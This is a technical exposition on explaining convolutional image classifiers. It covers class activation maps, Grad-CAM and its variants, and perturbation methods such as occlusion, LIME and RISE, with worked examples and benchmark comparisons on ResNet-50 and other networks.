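The 7 by 7 grid $M^c$ is the class activation map. Each cell contributes $M^c_{ij}/49$, and these contributions plus the constant $b_c$ add up to the logit. The calculation needs no gradients. One forward pass produces the feature maps, and the last layer's weights turn them into a map for each of the 1,000 classes.

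Zhou and colleagues used the sum of each feature map instead of its mean, and set $b_c$ to zero because the bias had little effect on accuracy. Many networks at the time ended in several fully connected layers, so the method didn't work on them directly. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with pooling and a single linear layer and trained the networks further, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two points. ResNet-50 already ends in pooling and a single linear layer, so it doesn't need this change. In their example of a domed building, the map for "dome" marked the round upper part and the map for "palace" marked the flat lower part.

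A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose there are two feature maps with four cells each, weights of 2 and −1, and no constant:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M = 2A^1 - A^2=\begin{pmatrix}8&-2\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

Both feature maps have a mean of 1, so the logit is 2 − 1 = 1. The cells of $M$ add up to 4, and dividing by the number of cells gives 1 again.

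These shares have a causal meaning that pixel attributions usually lack. Setting every feature map to zero in one cell lowers the logit by exactly that cell's share. In the example, doing this to the top left cell lowers the logit by 2, from 1 to −1. This holds for changes to the feature maps, not to the photograph, because covering the pixels under that cell would also change other cells.

Most published maps also go through a ReLU, which sets the negative cells to zero. In the example, only the 8 remains, and dividing by 4 gives 2, twice the logit. The map no longer shows that the two cells on the right together lowered the logit by 1. *Grad-CAM* justifies the ReLU by arguing that negative cells probably belong to other classes, and reports that maps without it were worse at locating the object. But locating the object is a different aim from explaining the score, which depends on the negative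 cells as much as the positive ones.

The ReLU also causes problems when comparing classes. Suppose a cell has a value of −2 for "volcano" and −6 for "sandbar". The value for "volcano" is 4 higher, but the ReLU sets both to zero. A contrastive map should therefore subtract the signed maps before applying any ReLU.

### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks with other endings and to earlier layers. It replaces the last layer's weight with the average gradient of the logit over the $Z$ cells of a feature map:

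$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{Grad-CAM} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object to the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

$$\text{HiResCAM}_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

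They also apply a ReLU for display.

At the output of ResNet-50's last block, the choice between the two methods makes no difference. The logit formula gives $\partial z_c/\partial A^k_{ij} = w_k^c/49$ for every cell of feature map $k$. Averaging 49 equal numbers changes nothing, so before the ReLU both methods return

$$\sum_k \frac{w_k^c}{49}A^k_{ij} = \frac{M^c_{ij}}{49}$$

This is the class activation map divided by a constant, which disappears when software rescales the colours. Draelos and Carin prove this and list ResNets among the networks it applies to, so switching to HiResCAM doesn't change the usual ResNet-50 map.

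The methods differ at earlier layers, where the gradient varies from cell to cell, partly because a later ReLU may be active at one position and inactive at another. Suppose a feature map has activations of 4 and 2 in two cells, with gradients of −1 and 3. The table gives all values before the final ReLU and includes two further methods, explained below.

| Method | Weight on the activations | First cell | Second cell | Total |
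|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | average gradient, 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| HiResCAM | own gradient, −1 and 3 | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| XGrad-CAM | activation-weighted average, ⅓ | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| LayerCAM | own gradient if positive, 0 and 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Grad-CAM highlights the first cell most, even though increasing its activation would lower the logit. Averaging the gradients can only rescale a whole feature map or flip its sign, so it cannot treat the two cells differently. But gradients in earlier layers are noisy, and averaging reduces that noise. HiResCAM also has no exactness guarantee in those layers. Applied to the pixels, HiResCAM is input times gradient.

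To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to build a ResNet-34 without global average pooling, in which every cell of every feature map has its own weight. They trained it on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object. In this network, HiResCAM, unlike Grad-CAM, gives each cell's exact share of the logit. Yet for most classes, crowd workers more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines (31.8% against 29.1%).

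### Do Grad-CAM maps add up to the logit?

At the output of ResNet-50's last block, the signed Grad-CAM map is identical to the HiResCAM map, as proved above, so the two have the same total. Setpal and Liu, who also use ResNet-50, remark that Grad-CAM maps, unlike HiResCAM maps, do not add up to the logit. This is correct for Grad-CAM in general. Its maps fail to add up to the logit at earlier layers, in networks with a separate weight for each cell, and after the ReLU, as in the example where the total rose from 1 to 2.

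They also use this remark to distinguish ContrastiveCAMs from DiffGradCAM. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the distinction mostly disappears. Before the ReLU, the mean version of DiffGradCAM is 1000/999 times the summary version of ContrastiveCAMs, because only the ContrastiveCAMs version includes the target class in the average it subtracts.

Cai points out that "the last convolutional layer" and "the layer before pooling" are different places, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In ResNet-50, batch normalisation, the addition of the skip connection and a ReLU come between them. At the output of the last convolution, the gradient is zero in every cell where that final ReLU is inactive, so it varies across the cells and the methods no longer agree. The output of the whole block, which PyTorch calls `layer4`, gives the exact map.

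### Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM and LayerCAM

Grad-CAM++ focuses on positive gradients and weights them using higher-order derivatives, which it approximates by squaring and cubing the gradients. XGrad-CAM takes a weighted average of the gradients for each feature map, giving more weight to cells with larger activations, so its total is the same as HiResCAM's, as in the table. LayerCAM sets negative gradients to zero and then multiplies each cell's gradient by its activation.

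At the output of ResNet-50's last block, XGrad-CAM is identical to Grad-CAM, but the other two methods differ because they discard evidence against the class before adding up the feature maps. With the earlier weights of 2 and −1, a cell with activations of 4 and 10 has a value of 8 − 10 = −2 in the class activation map, so on balance it counts against the class. LayerCAM ignores the second feature map and highlights the cell.

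In an example from Cai, ResNet-18 assigned its lowest probability for a photograph of a cat and a dog to "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid. When the orchid was the target class, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM still highlighted the animals, while Grad-CAM marked almost nothing. Cai concludes that Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM locate objects and do not explain the prediction. That seems right for pictures like this one, where the highlighted regions had little to do with the orchid's score.

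### ShapleyCAM

Cai also gives these methods a basis in game theory. The cells are players that cooperate to produce a score $U$, and removing a player means setting its activations to zero. A cell's Shapley value is the average change in the score when the cell joins, over all orders in which the cells could join. With 49 cells there are $2^{49}$ combinations, too many to run, so Cai approximates the score with a Taylor expansion around the complete feature maps.

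Let $X$ be the list of all activations, $X_j$ the same list with everything outside cell $j$ set to zero, $g$ the gradient of $U$ and $H$ its Hessian, the table of second derivatives. The Shapley value of cell $j$ is then approximately

$$\phi_j \approx g^\top X_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\,X^\top H X_j$$

The first term alone is HiResCAM. The second term corrects for cells whose effects depend on each other. For $U = x_1 x_2$ with both activations equal to 1, the first term gives each cell 1, which adds up to twice the score. The second term subtracts ½ from each cell, leaving each with its exact Shapley value of ½.

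ShapleyCAM uses $g - \frac{1}{2}HX$ in place of the gradient and averages the result over the cells, as Grad-CAM does. A variant, ShapleyCAM-H, skips the averaging. Software can calculate $HX$ without building the whole Hessian $H$, so ShapleyCAM needs only one more backward pass than Grad-CAM. With ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, ShapleyCAM took 40 minutes and Grad-CAM took 30.

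Cai compared the two on these images, using PyTorch's older V1 weights, the predicted class as the target and ReST as the score. Cai then used each map as a mask to either keep or remove the highlighted parts of the photograph. The first three rows show the effect of masking on the predicted class's probability, in percent.

| Measure | Grad-CAM, before pooling | ShapleyCAM, before pooling | Grad-CAM, last convolution | ShapleyCAM, last convolution |
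|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop, highlighted parts kept (lower is better) | 13.84 | 13.85 | 16.91 | 16.98 |
| Average drop, highlighted parts removed (higher is better) | 43.82 | 43.84 | 38.37 | 38.38 |
| Images where keeping them raised the probability (higher is better) | 40.05 | 40.17 | 36.21 | 36.25 |
| ADCC, a combined score (higher is better) | 78.64 | 78.77 | 78.53 | 78.59 |

ShapleyCAM scores higher in six of the eight comparisons, but by at most 0.13. In the first three rows, the choice of layer matters far more than the choice of method. Maps with random weights had an ADCC of about 48, so both methods are clearly better than chance.

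The gain is small because ResNet-50 is piecewise linear, since it consists of weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling. The second derivatives of its logits are therefore zero almost everywhere, and ShapleyCAM would give the same map as Grad-CAM if the score were the logit. With ReST, the only curvature comes from softmax, and it nearly vanishes when the network is confident. ShapleyCAM's correction thus misses what happens when removing a cell switches a ReLU on or off, which is the main way cells in earlier layers interact.

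ADCC is also a doubtful measure for such small differences. It combines the average drop with rewards for small maps and for maps that stay similar after masking. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) tested it with a meaningless map that was 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. This map scored about as well on ADCC as real methods did, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. Cai acknowledges a similar weakness in several of the measures.

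### What the picture hides

To lay the 7 by 7 map over the photograph, software enlarges it to 224 by 224, usually with bilinear interpolation, which makes each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) point out in *CAMERAS* that the enlarged map has 1,024 times as many values as the original, so interpolation produces 99.9% of them.

The smooth outline of a highlighted region therefore comes mostly from enlarging the map, which fills in values between cells without measuring the pixels there. For example, halfway between cells with values of 8 and −2, the picture shows 3, or 4 if the software applies the ReLU before enlarging the map.

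This is standard practice in applied work. *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025), for example, enlarges ResNet-50's 7 by 7 maps this way for children's chest X-rays. The loss of detail can matter when the evidence covers a small area. In *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026), the highlighted area on a leaf with downy mildew was coarser than the visible symptom.

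Before colouring a map, software usually rescales its values to run from 0 to 1, separately for each image and class. The colours therefore don't show how strong the evidence is. If the highest cell is 8 in one class's map and 0.08 in another's, both appear in the same deep red. A class with a probability of 0.0001 can look as well supported as one with 0.9. The picture is blank only if no cell is positive, which may have been nearly the case for Cai's orchid.

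Rescaling a signed map by subtracting its minimum and dividing by its range causes a different problem, because a cell that contributed nothing can then appear to support the class slightly. The example's values of 8, −2, 0 and −2 become 1, 0, 0.2 and 0. To avoid both problems, one can show positive and negative values in different colours, use the same scale for all classes of an image, and print each class's logit and probability beside its map.

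Each cell of the map can depend on nearly the whole photograph, although enlarging the map suggests that it describes only the patch beneath it. The area of the image that can affect a cell is called its receptive field, and its width follows from the filter sizes. A 3 by 3 filter reaches one position further on each side, so it widens the field by twice the current spacing between positions, measured in pixels. In PyTorch's ResNet-50, the first convolution widens the field from 1 to 7 pixels, max pooling adds 4, and the four stages of blocks add 24, 56, 176 and 160. The total is 427 pixels, almost twice the width of the image.

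Pixels near the centre of a cell's receptive field usually influence it more, because more routes through the network connect them to the cell. This is why the maps often highlight the right object. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls the step from cells to pixels "a huge leap of trust" but notes that convolutional networks preserve information about location. Even so, a cell can respond to pixels outside the area it covers on the map. When VGG-16 classified a photograph as "greyhound" and the map highlighted a book, the cells over the book might have been responding partly to the dog beside it. The map alone can't show whether they were, but covering the book and running the network again could.

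### Earlier layers and finer maps

Using an earlier layer can give a finer map. The first of ResNet-50's four stages of blocks has a 56 by 56 grid, but its feature maps mostly respond to edges and textures that many classes share. *Grad-CAM* reports that maps from shallower ResNet layers were much worse at separating classes. *CASE* (2025) also found that the choice of layer in a ResNet affects whether the maps for the top two classes differ.

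The best method may depend on the layer. *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (2026) compared methods on a ResNet that identifies speakers. LayerCAM did better than Grad-CAM in the first two of the network's four stages, about as well in the third, and worse in the fourth. This fits the earlier example, because keeping each cell's own gradient matters most where gradients vary from cell to cell. It is uncertain whether the result carries over to photographs.

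*Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification* (2025) averaged Grad-CAM maps from the second-to-last and third-to-last groups of layers in ResNet-50. The averaged map has a finer resolution than the usual one, but its cells no longer add up to the logit.

RefineCAM, which Domeniconi and colleagues propose, multiplies the maps instead. It enlarges the maps from a shallow layer and the deeper layers to the size of the image and multiplies them pixel by pixel, so a pixel keeps a high value only if every layer gives it one. A region that one of the maps misses cannot return. On ResNet-18, this raised the score of Grad-CAM++ from 0.37 to 0.51 and that of ShapleyCAM from 0.42 to 0.57, but lowered that of Guided Grad-CAM from 0.51 to 0.44. (Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by guided backpropagation, so its fine detail comes from a method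 that hardly depends on the class.)

These results are weaker evidence than they look. The group devised the score, ARCC, itself, and it partly rewards small maps. Multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 tends to make maps smaller: a pixel with a value of 0.5 in each of four layers gets a value of about 0.06. The comparison also started from maps of the shallowest layer, so it shows that deeper layers can clean up a noisy shallow map, but not that the result explains the prediction better than the ordinary map from the last block.

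Another option is to keep the last layer and enlarge the image, which gives a finer grid. Finer grids can help to locate objects. When Zhou and colleagues removed layers from GoogLeNet to get a 14 by 14 grid instead of 7 by 7, the localisation error for the top class fell from 60.1% to 56.4%, although the classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%. CAMERAS leaves the network unchanged and runs it on several copies of the image, the largest about 1,000 pixels wide, which gives a grid of roughly 31 by 31. It keeps only the copies for which the prediction stays the same, averages their activations and gradients, and multiplies the two averages.

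Jalwana and colleagues report up to 27.5% fewer errors on the pointing game, another localisation test, which checks whether a map's highest point falls on the object. Enlarging a photograph also changes the network's activations and usually the logit, even if the top class stays the same. The sharper map therefore describes an average over several inputs, and its cells don't add up to the logit of the original photograph.

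In *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, Farvardin and Chapman (2026) change the network instead. They assign each class its own group of final feature maps and use the average over the group's maps and cells as the class's score. Averaging over the maps alone gives the Grad-CAM map directly. Modified skip connections keep the groups aligned through the layers, so one can see how the map develops from layer to layer. In a photograph of a stork, the early layers also responded to the grass, but this response faded after the ninth layer. Because the final feature maps are never negative and the weights are all positive, no cell can lower its own class's score, and evidence against a class can appear only as evidence for another.

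## What is learned by hiding parts of the image?

To find out whether a greyhound's head matters for the "greyhound" score, we can cover the head and run the network again. This is more direct than using gradients or class activation maps, which require access to the inside of the network. It needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on a classifier available only through a web service.

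Measuring a region's effect by hiding it is difficult because there are usually far too many combinations of visible and hidden regions to try them all, as with the 49 cells in ShapleyCAM. A partly covered image also differs from the photographs in the training data, so the score may change because of the cover itself rather than the loss of what it covers.

### One patch at a time

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. This method is known as occlusion. The attribution of position $i$ is

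$$R_i = f(x) - f(\bar{x}^{\,i})$$

where $f$ is the chosen output and $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ is the image with the square centred on $i$. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped when the square covered the dog's face. The top class at those positions was "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map responded to text on the car, but the prediction depended most on the wheel. Strong activations therefore don't always have a large effect on the score.

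The map depends on the size of the square. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) placed a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, squares of up to 29 pixels gave blank maps because enough of the ball remained visible. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, larger squares highlighted larger areas, which eventually exceeded the size of the ball. Nobody knows in advance how large the relevant evidence is, so no single square size suits every photograph.

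### Random masks

LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, hides several regions at once. It first divides the image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels. It then greys out random sets of segments, runs the network on each edited picture and fits a linear model to the scores:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{m} \pi(m)\Big(f(x_m) - \beta_0 - \sum_k \beta_k m_k\Big)^2$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if segment $k$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, $x_m$ is the edited picture, and the weight $\pi(m)$ is larger for pictures closer to the original. The coefficient $\beta_k$ is the attribution of segment $k$.

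According to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), LIME's default segmentation algorithm is Quick-Shift. It uses only the pixels, so the outlines in a LIME map give no information about the network.

RISE does without segments. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the attribution of a pixel as the average score over all masks that leave it visible:

$$R_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M)\,\big|\,M_i = 1\big]$$

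The symbol $\odot$ means that each pixel is multiplied by its mask value. RISE estimates the average by adding up many random masks, each multiplied by the score of the image it masks, and dividing by the number of masks times the average mask value. Each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid whose cells are zero or one with equal probability. RISE then enlarges the grid smoothly and shifts it by a random amount. Hiding individual pixels at random would produce speckle, which can change the score sharply for reasons unrelated to the object.

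In one example, a ResNet-50 reported a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

### Two regions that count only together

Suppose a picture has two regions, and the score is 10 if both are visible and 0 otherwise. Hiding either region lowers the score by 10, so occlusion gives each an attribution of 10. A method that shows each region alone gives each an attribution of 0, because the score stays at 0 when only one is visible.

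The Shapley value averages over both situations. The calculation is the one behind ShapleyCAM, with image regions in place of cells:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where the sum runs over all $n!$ orders of adding the regions and $S$ contains those that came before $i$. In the example, each region gains 10 if it comes second and 0 if it comes first, so each gets 5. Shapley values always satisfy completeness, with the empty picture as the baseline.

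With 50 regions, we have to sample random orders instead. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders sampled. In the example, the gains have a standard deviation of 5, so 100 orders give a standard error of 0.5. LIME's linear fit also produces Shapley values with a particular choice of weights, and KernelSHAP uses this fit to estimate them.

The table compares this case with one where either region alone is enough for the full score of 10. Both regions get the same attribution in every row.

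| Method | Both regions needed | Either region enough |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one region (occlusion) | 10 | 0 |
| Show one region alone | 0 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 |
| LIME, equal weights for all four pictures | 5 | 5 |
| LIME, weight halved for each hidden region | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| RISE | 5 | 10 |
| RISE, for a third region that has no effect | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Each of these numbers correctly measures something different. Occlusion misses evidence that appears twice, such as two identical dogs, because hiding one leaves the other visible. The Shapley value gives both dogs credit, but it cannot distinguish two regions that raise the score only when both are visible from two that duplicate each other. Reporting the effect of hiding each region along with the effect of showing it alone would separate the two cases.

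The more weight LIME gives to lightly edited pictures, the closer it comes to occlusion. RISE gives a region with no effect the average score over all masks, rather than zero. Its maps can therefore rank regions, but the values are not shares of the score.

### Optimised masks

Instead of sampling masks, one can search for the smallest one that destroys the prediction. A method called meaningful perturbation, from 2017, gives every pixel a value $m_i$ between 0 (unchanged) and 1 (fully blurred) and adjusts these values by gradient descent. Bansal and colleagues give the quantity it minimises as

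$$\lambda_1 \sum_i |m_i| + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(m) + \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[f(\text{edited image, shifted by } \tau)\big]$$

The last term is the target's probability, averaged over small random shifts of the picture. The other two terms are regularisers, penalties that discourage unwanted solutions. The first keeps the blurred area small. The second, total variation (TV), adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values. A row of values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has the same area as 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, but its total variation is 5 instead of 1.

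Without such penalties, the search could find a speckled pattern that fools the network, as an adversarial attack does. The random shifts and optimising a small mask before enlarging it also help prevent this.

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are hard to choose. Extremal perturbations, a later version that Gu and colleagues describe, fix the mask's area in advance and keep the mask smooth. The user can search for the tenth of the picture that matters most, then repeat the search with a different area.

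An optimised mask instead shows which regions to hide to lower the class score. If a high score requires two regions together, hiding either one is enough, and the search may pick a different one each time. If either region is enough for a high score, the mask has to hide both. These methods evaluate a mask by the network's output, but gradient descent also requires access to the network's internals.

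### Hiding feature maps

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM apply the idea to class activation maps. They don't use gradients, but they do need the feature maps.

Score-CAM enlarges each final feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and uses it as a mask. The target's score on the masked image determines the feature map's weight, which replaces Grad-CAM's average gradient. Ablation-CAM leaves the image unchanged and sets one feature map at a time to zero. Each map's weight is the resulting fall in the target's score, divided by the original score.

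At the output of ResNet-50's last block, one can calculate this fall without running anything. If $\bar{A}^k$ is the mean of feature map $k$, removing it lowers the logit by $w_k^c \bar{A}^k$. The Ablation-CAM map before its ReLU is therefore

$$\frac{1}{z_c}\sum_k w_k^c\,\bar{A}^k A^k_{ij}$$

Apart from the constant in front, this is the class activation map with an extra factor of $\bar{A}^k$. Suppose two feature maps have the same last-layer weight, but means of 1 and 3. The class activation map weights their activations equally, while Ablation-CAM counts the second map's activations three times as much. For this network, Ablation-CAM takes more work and gives a less exact attribution, because its cells no longer add up to the logit.

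### How many runs does it take?

The table gives the number of forward passes through ResNet-50 per photograph, for a 224 by 224 input, not counting the pass on the unedited photograph.

| Method | Typical settings | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 64-pixel square, steps of 8 pixels | 441 |
| Occlusion | 29-pixel square, steps of 3 pixels | 4,356 |
| LIME | 1,000 random masks | 1,000 |
| RISE | 8,000 random masks | 8,000 |
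| Shapley values | 50 regions, 100 random orders | about 4,900 |
| Meaningful perturbation | 300 steps | 300 forward, 300 backward |
| Score-CAM | one mask per feature map | 2,048 |
| Ablation-CAM | one removal per feature map | 2,048, last layer only |

The number of orders for Shapley values is only an example, since users choose it according to the precision they need.

To judge whether the extra computation is worthwhile, researchers often compare insertion and deletion scores. The insertion score is the target class's average probability as pixels are restored in ranked order, so higher is better. The deletion score is the same average as pixels are removed in that order, so lower is better. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Petsiuk and colleagues measured insertion scores of 0.727 for RISE, 0.694 for LIME, 0.677 for Grad-CAM and 0.662 for occlusion. RISE scored 0.05 higher than Grad-CAM but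 needed thousands of times as many forward passes. It also had the best deletion score of the four.

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM were slower than Grad-CAM and had worse insertion scores when *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) compared them on ConvNeXt-Small, another convolutional network. Score-CAM took 0.82 seconds per map and scored 0.543, while Ablation-CAM took 0.74 seconds and scored 0.589. Grad-CAM took less than 0.02 seconds and scored 0.627.

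### What takes the place of the hidden part?

A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so hiding a region means replacing it with something, and the replacement can be evidence for a class. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 by 16 squares in ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the picture was black, most new predictions had little to do with the original class. Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first.

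The choice of fill colour affects LIME maps. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps for ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the top segments for every pair of colours. The top segments agreed hardly more than randomly chosen segments would. Blacking out the top regions of a LIME map also changed predictions about as often as blacking out random regions.

RISE, LIME and Shapley sampling typically hide around half the picture, so they are more exposed to this problem than occlusion, where a 64-pixel square covers only 8%. The shape of the hidden area matters too. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that removing scattered pixels at random can change a prediction more than removing them in an orderly way, because the pattern influences the network. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may mistake an oval patch on a plain background for a balloon.

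Blurring avoids hard edges but leaves some information in the image. If the blurred area is small, a good classifier can often infer what was there from the surroundings and the remaining colours, so blurring is a poor way to test whether a small detail matters.

A generative model can fill the gap with realistic content instead. Averaged over many possible fillings, the score becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,\big|\,X_S = x_S\big]$$

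which is the expected score given only the visible part $x_S$. The pictures look more natural, but the generator may put the evidence back. If it paints a new ear on the dog, hiding the ear appears to have no effect, even if the classifier relies on ears. The attribution then depends partly on what the generator has learned.

Retraining the classifier on pictures with missing squares is another option. When Jain and colleagues did this with half the squares missing, the ResNet's predictions became much more stable. But the maps then explain the retrained network, not the original. Vision transformers can leave out hidden patches altogether, so nothing has to replace those patches.

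### How much do the settings matter?

Bansal and colleagues measured how much maps change when only one setting changes, using 1,735 ImageNet photographs. They compared maps with SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. The results for an ordinary ResNet-50 were:

| Setting changed | Similarity of maps | Average insertion score | Typical variation per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
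| Occlusion, square of 52 to 54 pixels | 0.963 | 0.596 | 0.023 |
| Occlusion, square of 5 to 53 pixels | 0.824 | 0.485 | 0.149 |
| LIME, random seed | 0.555 | 0.722 | 0.042 |
| Meaningful perturbation, random seed | 0.722 | 0.618 | 0.056 |

The random seed affects the explanation, though it should not, since it only determines which masks LIME draws or where the search for an optimised mask starts. With $N$ masks that each hide half the segments, the standard error of a LIME coefficient is roughly $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is how far scores typically fall from the linear fit. For $\sigma = 0.2$ and 1,000 masks, this is 0.013. If 50 segments share a probability of 0.5, the average attribution is 0.01, so a different seed can easily reorder the weaker segments.

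Similar maps can have different scores. Varying the occlusion square over the wide range changed the maps less than changing LIME's seed did, but it changed the insertion score more than three times as much.

Averages over a dataset also hide much of the instability. Changing the seed alters individual LIME maps but barely affects the mean insertion score over all the photographs. Changing the number of segments moved that mean about 130 times as much as changing the seed did. A paper can therefore report a stable average for a method whose map of a particular photograph is unreliable. Running the method with several seeds and comparing the maps is an easy way to check for this.

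Adversarial training made the optimised masks much more stable, raising their similarity across seeds to 0.948. LIME improved only to 0.672, probably because learning to resist tiny pixel changes does not help the classifier much when LIME hides whole segments.

### Starting from a good mask

Recent search methods rank image regions by testing how they affect the chosen class's score. Greedy search starts with an empty image and repeatedly adds the region that raises the score most, until the image is complete. It has trouble with regions that raise the score only when they appear together. In the two-region example, neither region raises the score alone, so the first choice is arbitrary.

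Gu and colleagues address this by searching for a good combination first. Their method, TRACE, divides the picture into about 64 regions and tests masks that show exactly eight. It draws 32 masks, keeps the seven with the highest scores and makes their regions more likely to appear in the next draw. After five rounds, it takes the best mask found, ranks the regions within it and keeps the shortest list that reaches 80% of the mask's score. A greedy search then ranks the remaining regions. A second method, CoPAIR, gets its starting mask by merging the regions into larger groups and testing the groups singly and in pairs.

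The results for ResNet-101 on correctly classified ImageNet photographs were:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 | – |
| Greedy search | 0.841 | 0.130 | 4,080 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.839 | 0.145 | 3,650 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.848 | 0.142 | 3,730 |
| PhaseWin, a faster search | 0.804 | 0.148 | 1,750 |
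| TRACE, then PhaseWin | 0.821 | 0.158 | 1,520 |

The large gain comes from replacing random masks with search. This is partly to be expected, because the search maximises the same kind of score that the insertion test measures. Starting greedy search from the better mask raises the insertion score by only 0.007 and makes the deletion score worse, so the title "A Good Initialization is All You Need" seems too strong for this network.

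The gain was larger on CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained on images and text, where TRACE raised the insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868. On a subset of 100 photographs, random starting masks did worse than plain greedy search, so the choice of mask matters there. But the result also depends on the mask's size. The four best regions from an eight-region search shared only 43% of their members with the mask from a four-region search.

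### Learning to produce the ranking

Schinagl and colleagues avoid the search by training a second network, the explainer, which takes a photograph and a target class and outputs a map. Their method, AHA, trains the explainer to achieve good deletion and insertion scores on a fixed classifier.

Sorting regions by importance has no useful gradient, so AHA replaces the sorted order with a table of numbers between 0 and 1 that give each region's share of each rank. It compares the regions' values with evenly spaced target values, one per rank, and rescales the table until every row and column adds up to one. With two regions and a smoothing parameter of 0.1, values of 0.9 and 0.1 give the first region a 0.98 share of first place, while values of 0.55 and 0.45 give it only 0.62. Adding up each region's shares of the top ranks produces a soft mask, which lets gradients flow from the classifier's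 score back to the explainer.

For the classifier ViT-B/16, training took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards. A new map then takes 0.016 seconds. Three optional steps of further training on the photograph improve the map but raise the time to 0.55 seconds. On ConvNeXt-Small, AHA had a much better deletion score than Grad-CAM, 0.174 against 0.275, but a worse insertion score, 0.591 against 0.627. The extra steps raised its insertion score to 0.608, still below Grad-CAM's, although AHA trains on that measure.

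Without these steps, AHA does not run the classifier when it makes a map. Schinagl and colleagues tested the effect of this by training ViT-B/16 further on ImageNet with a white circle added to every training picture of sunglasses. The new classifier recognised all sunglasses pictures that had the circle. The explainer, trained on the old classifier, still highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. The map moved to the circle only as the extra steps ran the new classifier.

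## Do the maps change when another class is chosen?

A map for "greyhound" should differ from a map for "tench", because the two logits depend on different features of the photograph. Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for every target class, so it can show at best what the network responds to in general. For the other methods, how much the map changes depends on the classes compared, the layer the map comes from and how the network's last layer was trained.

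### The two likeliest classes

In *CASE*, Williamson, Dwyer and Ji compared the map for an image's most likely class with the map for its second most likely class. They sampled 1,000 validation images for each of four networks and kept those that the network classified correctly. For each image and method, they took the 5% of pixels with the highest values in each map and measured the share that the two maps had in common. This overlap is 100% for identical maps and about 5% for unrelated ones.

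They then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for a median, to check whether the median overlap was below 50%. A method passes if the p-value is below 0.05. The results on ImageNet were:

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | < 0.0001 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 | < 0.0001 | 0.018 | < 0.0001 |
| LayerCAM | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
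| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| CASE, their own method | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Failing such a test usually shows only a lack of evidence, as with Grad-CAM's p-value of 0.87 on ConvNeXt. A p-value of 1 is more informative, because in a one-sided test it means that the results lie far on the other side of the threshold. So on ResNet-50, the Grad-CAM maps for the top two classes probably share more than half of their highest pixels on a typical image.

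This result still doesn't mean Grad-CAM is insensitive to the class. The 50% threshold is a choice, and it is ten times the overlap expected between unrelated maps. The test also compares only the top 5% of pixels, which cover about two and a half cells of a 7 by 7 map, so two maps with the same peak fail even if they differ everywhere else.

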